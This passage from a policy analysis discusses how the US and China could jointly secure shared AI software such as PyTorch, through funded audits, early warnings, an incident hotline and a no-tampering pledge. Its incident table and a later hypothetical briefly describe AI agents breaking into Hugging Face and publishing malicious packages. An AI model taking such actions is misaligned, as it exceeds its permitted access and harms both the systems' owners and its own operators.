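- It could help the rival's AI more than the government's own.
- It could expose secrets.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

The table applies their test to security work and gives rough ratings for repairing public code such as PyTorch, protecting private model weights from theft, and using AI systems to defend computer networks.

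| Risk | Repairing public code | Protecting private weights | AI for cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous AI everywhere | Low | Low | High, because a system that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers |
| More help to the rival | Low, because everyone gets the same release | Medium, because the side with weaker protection learns more | High, because the side with the weaker system learns more |
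| Exposed secrets | Low once a fix is public, high before | High | High |
| Opportunity for harm | Medium, because a contributor could plant a backdoor | Medium, because a partner could weaken a shared standard | High, because testers may need access to private systems |

Fixing a flaw in PyTorch exposes few secrets because anyone can already read the code, though the flaw itself is sensitive until the fix is released. A bug report that includes the error log from a large training job may also show how many chips a company has and what it is training. Engineers can avoid this by instead sending a short program that triggers the same error, which maintainers usually prefer.

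Some repairs speed up AI development. A fix that stops crashes in training jobs running on thousands of chips could save a company weeks. A government that fears its rival's progress might resent that, but PyTorch publishes such fixes in the same release as its security repairs.

Companies that keep their weights private cannot be so open about how they protect them. Bucknall and colleagues think each company's security measures must stay confidential, but that rivals could develop common standards. These might include a way for outsiders to check that a company protects its weights properly without seeing them, as inspectors do with nuclear material. Even this would be difficult now. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers. China called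 the accusation groundless. Distillation does not require stolen weights, but an American company is unlikely to discuss its defences with a firm that its government has accused of copying.

Working together on AI cyber defence would be riskier still. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know how the grid's computers work, and few governments would share that information with a rival. Testers also use techniques that get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could apply them to its own models.

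Public code is therefore the best place to start. Engineers and governments could widen the work there in four ways, described from easiest to hardest.

### Shared money for audits and emergencies

The PyTorch Foundation already has American and Chinese members, and the Linux Foundation interprets the export rules as allowing it to accept fees even from companies on the Entity List.

Some shared funding exists. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that Microsoft and Google began funding in 2022, pays for security work in open-source software, including at the Python Software Foundation. In 2023 Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the British company Stability AI jointly commissioned an audit of safetensors. The security company Trail of Bits carried it out and found no way to make a file run code, but it found gaps in how the library checked files, which the library's developers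 closed.

American and Chinese companies could commission an audit of PyTorch in the same way. Suppose it costs $600,000 and is worth $100,000 to each of ten companies. No company will pay for it alone, although it is worth $1 million to them together. The foundation could ask for pledges and collect the money only if at least eight companies sign up. If exactly eight do, each pays $75,000 and comes out $25,000 ahead, and none gains by pulling out, because the audit would be cancelled. The other two get the results for free, but this does not stop the audit. The plan can still fail if every company expects the others to refuse, so somebody trusted, such as the foundation's board, has to organise it.

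The money could also pay for an emergency team. When a serious flaw appears, the team would copy the fix into older versions, so that fewer users wait as long as Debian's did for the `torch.load` repair. After a poisoned release, it would check whether mirrors such as Tsinghua's still hosted the bad copy, and warn users in Chinese and English. Chinese engineers could do much of this without permission to publish PyTorch releases, so the team would not add publishing accounts for an attacker to steal.

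Rivals may also be unusually good at checking each other's work. If an American and a Chinese company each rebuilt PyTorch's releases from the public source and compared the results, an attacker would have to corrupt both companies' builds and the official one to go undetected. Two companies from the same country might both obey an order from their government, but a joint order from Washington and Beijing is hard to imagine. The comparison cannot cover Nvidia's closed libraries, which only Nvidia can build.

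The main obstacle is that the companies have other priorities, above all supporting their own chips. Politics could also be an obstacle. A joint security fund with Huawei would draw scrutiny from senators who already worry about Chinese code in open-source projects, and full American sanctions on Huawei would end its payments. But the foundation could start with a small audit, which needs neither government's approval.

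### Flaws that AI systems find

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

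On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against sensitive requests. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might find such models useful for defence, but consider such access too politically sensitive even to discuss at the official talks.

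Chinese developers can benefit without using the model, because when a Glasswing member reports a flaw to PyTorch, the fix reaches everyone. Anthropic's April announcement named the Linux Foundation among the first partners. It is unclear whether maintainers in China, or those of projects that Chinese companies started, such as verl, could get access to the model through a foundation.

The members' main advantage is extra time to install fixes. Suppose a cloud company needs ten days to test and install a new PyTorch version, and attackers with good AI tools need two days to turn a published fix into an attack. A company that first hears of the flaw when the fix is published is exposed for eight days, while a member that received the fix privately ten days earlier has already installed it.

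Giving Chinese companies the same early warning would be the obvious remedy, but China's two-day rule could require them to report it to the government, and the American exemption for published software may not cover such warnings.

A partial warning would avoid most of this. OpenSSL's developers already announce the date of an important security release in advance and say how serious the worst flaw is, without describing it. If PyTorch's maintainers did the same, companies in both countries could have engineers and tests ready, and there would be no technical detail for anyone to report or leak. If that preparation cut the ten days to five, a company without private access would be exposed for three days instead of eight.

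Chinese companies could also do some of the searching. Their AI models are only slightly behind the best American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Reports from several AI systems would pile up quickly, and somebody has to check each one. The companies could help by sending a tested fix with every report and telling the maintainers which parts of the code they are searching, so that two teams don't examine the same functions.

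Maintaining the software will still take more time than volunteers can give. Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security groups when it announced Glasswing, and other AI companies that send maintainers large numbers of security reports could do the same.

### Alerts between governments

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that they had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that month (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides announced a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name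 for it.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new US-China AI dialogue was meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would begin. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions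 this. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

Attacks on shared software may not count as AI incidents. Investment manager Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that much depends on whether the governments define an "incident" and on who answers at each end (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). In September, Bessent described the channel as one for AI incidents that could threaten national security. By November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he was describing it as one for serious incidents involving either side's models. The table applies both descriptions to events like those of 2026.

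| Event | Serious incident involving a country's models? | AI incident that could threaten national security? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic's model publishes a malicious package that runs on 15 computers | Perhaps too small | Probably not |
| Criminals spread a worm through PyPI and reach AI companies | No, because no model caused it | Perhaps, if it reached important systems |
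| Somebody plants a backdoor in PyTorch | No, unless a model planted it | Yes, if the governments count AI software as AI |

A backdoor in PyTorch, the most dangerous event for users of shared software, could fall outside the channel. The governments could fix this by adding one sentence that defines an incident to include tampering with widely used AI software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a common definition of "AI incident" is suitable for cooperation, partly because it requires sharing few secrets.

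Warnings sent between governments would also be too slow. Malicious packages often do their damage within hours, as the malicious release of LiteLLM did, and PyPI's staff can remove one long before a warning has passed through two ministries. Governments would be more useful afterwards, for example in getting Chinese mirrors and state-owned companies to delete the bad version.

The channel might help most when one government suspects the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking. A poisoned software release raises the same problem. If an American company's test agent accidentally published a malicious package that damaged a Chinese bank, the American government would want to explain the accident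 quickly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a notification system needs only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable, not deep trust.

Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says they then used it little. Their armed forces are negotiating an agreement on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

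The AI dialogue is also part of the trade talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Officials who negotiate tariffs may know little about software packages, and might be tempted to withhold a warning while they bargain over something else. The countries' computer-emergency teams, CISA in the United States and CNCERT in China, would be better contacts for software. Private organisations also need to be included, since a registry or security company usually learns of a bad release first. The Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani told The Straits Times that the plan did not involve them.

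### A promise not to tamper

Both governments could go further and promise not to plant backdoors in software that both countries use. They have already accepted something similar on paper. In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on voluntary rules for how states should behave online. Under these rules, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions", report flaws responsibly and share information about remedies. The UN General Assembly later asked all members to be guided by the rules.

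The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an unofficial body of former officials and experts with members from both countries, was more specific in its 2019 final report. It called on governments and others not to tamper with products during development or production if doing so could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. It did not intend to forbid narrow operations, such as altering a few devices to spy on a military target. A backdoor in PyTorch would clearly break the rule, because every user would install it.

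Nobody enforces either rule. If a country broke one, others would have to discover the backdoor and then prove who planted it, and nobody has yet proved who planted the one in XZ Utils. Suppose a government gains 10 units of benefit from a backdoor and loses 50 if it is caught. It would gain on average from planting one if the chance of being caught were below 20%, and the XZ case suggests the chance may be lower than that.

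A government also has less self-interest in refraining from planting a backdoor than in reporting an accidental flaw, which its rival might find too. Tan's backdoor accepted commands only from someone with a particular secret key. An agency that planted a similar one in PyTorch could use it against China while American companies remained fairly safe, unless the key leaked. A promise not to plant backdoors would therefore have to restrain governments more than a promise to report flaws would.

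The closest precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American firms over the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials said China was breaking its promise, which China denied. A ban on tampering with shared software would be even harder to monitor, since a backdoor can look like an ordinary mistake.

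The governments also disagree about where to negotiate. After the September summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would keep up its dialogue with the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

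They could avoid that argument by making separate statements. MacCarthy and Schonander point to November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side's policy depended on the other's, so they only had to settle when and how to announce them. Statements about PyTorch and PyPI could work the same way. They would be weak, but an official who opposed a tampering operation could cite them, and a government caught tampering would be more embarrassed.

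The governments could strengthen the promise by agreeing to help investigate. If someone traced a malicious change to an account in Shanghai, Chinese police could obtain the account's records, and American police could do the same for an account in Chicago. A government's refusal to help would prove nothing, but it would look bad if it kept refusing. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two countries already have agreements to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, so joint work against criminals such as TeamPCP may be a more realistic start than investigations of each other's spies.

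### What European law already requires

American and Chinese companies that sell software in the European Union will have to follow the same security rules under its Cyber Resilience Act, whatever their own governments agree. The act became law in 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold there, wherever the maker is based. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027.

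If a company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies that break the main rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

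The duty most relevant to shared software begins in December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, will have to tell the component's maintainers and share the code for any fix it has written. A Chinese or American company that sells a product containing PyTorch in Germany could no longer repair only its own copy without reporting the flaw. The law would then require the kind of upstream report that Zhou and Song made voluntarily.

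The law would not reach a Chinese cloud company that serves only customers in China. It largely exempts open-source projects that do not sell anything, and a foundation such as the PyTorch Foundation would probably face only light duties and no fines. A company can also share a poor fix that the maintainers then have to rewrite.

In October 2023 several dozen security specialists warned, in an open letter about an earlier draft of the European law, that the 24-hour rule would give many government agencies a list of unrepaired flaws. Their objection resembles the American complaint about China's two-day rule. The European rule is narrower because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using, while the Chinese rule covers flaws in a company's products generally. European authorities may also delay passing on a report for security reasons. Still, a company that sells in both markets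 may have to send details of the same unrepaired flaw to authorities in both, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

European officials will receive reports from both American and Chinese companies about attacks on the same components, while neither Washington nor Beijing can expect such reports from the other's firms. The officials could use them to warn both governments, even if the hotline between the two capitals is out of use.

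### Should governments stay out of it?

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the official AI talks modest, with regular meetings of technical experts on a short list of shared dangers and no bargaining or binding treaty. They would exclude three disputed subjects: export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models. They argue that China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and that the American government itself encourages open models.

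Their advice leaves room for joint hardening. They say that discussing how to make open-source models more secure "would make sense", and their list of dangers includes cyberattacks and defective code. Repairs to PyTorch fit their rule against bargaining, since a company can send a fix without asking for anything in return. A formal promise not to tamper fits their approach less well, because they don't want the talks to aim even for shared norms.

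Official attention could also harm work that now goes on quietly. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander the discussion shifted towards trade. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar danger in shared standards, where political concerns can displace scientific ones.

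Some American arguments for dialogue would do little to reassure Chinese engineers. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, argued in July that talks help Washington learn about China's AI, including its vulnerabilities and "how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that might tell Alibaba's researchers to be more careful about what they send abroad.

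If software security became part of the official relationship, it could suffer whenever the relationship did. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit began. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the current calm. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Beijing could suspend a joint programme for PyTorch as it suspended the military hotline, but it would find it much harder to stop every engineer from reporting flaws.

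But keeping quiet does not prevent government involvement, as Russian kernel developers learned from American sanctions and Alibaba Cloud from its suspension over Log4Shell. Both governments already affect this work through rules that were not written for shared AI software and are hard for volunteers to interpret.

The two governments could help by giving clearer permission, without running any of the work themselves. The Commerce Department could confirm in writing that maintainers may warn a listed company about a security fix shortly before they publish it. The Treasury could issue a general licence, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions to discuss and repair flaws in public code with people at sanctioned companies. China could state that a researcher who finds a flaw in PyTorch may also warn the maintainers of projects that depend on it, such as vLLM, even if those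 maintainers live abroad.

Either government could do this alone at any time. American critics would probably call it a favour to Huawei, but the Commerce Department set a precedent in 2020 when it made an exception for warnings about flaws in Huawei's equipment.
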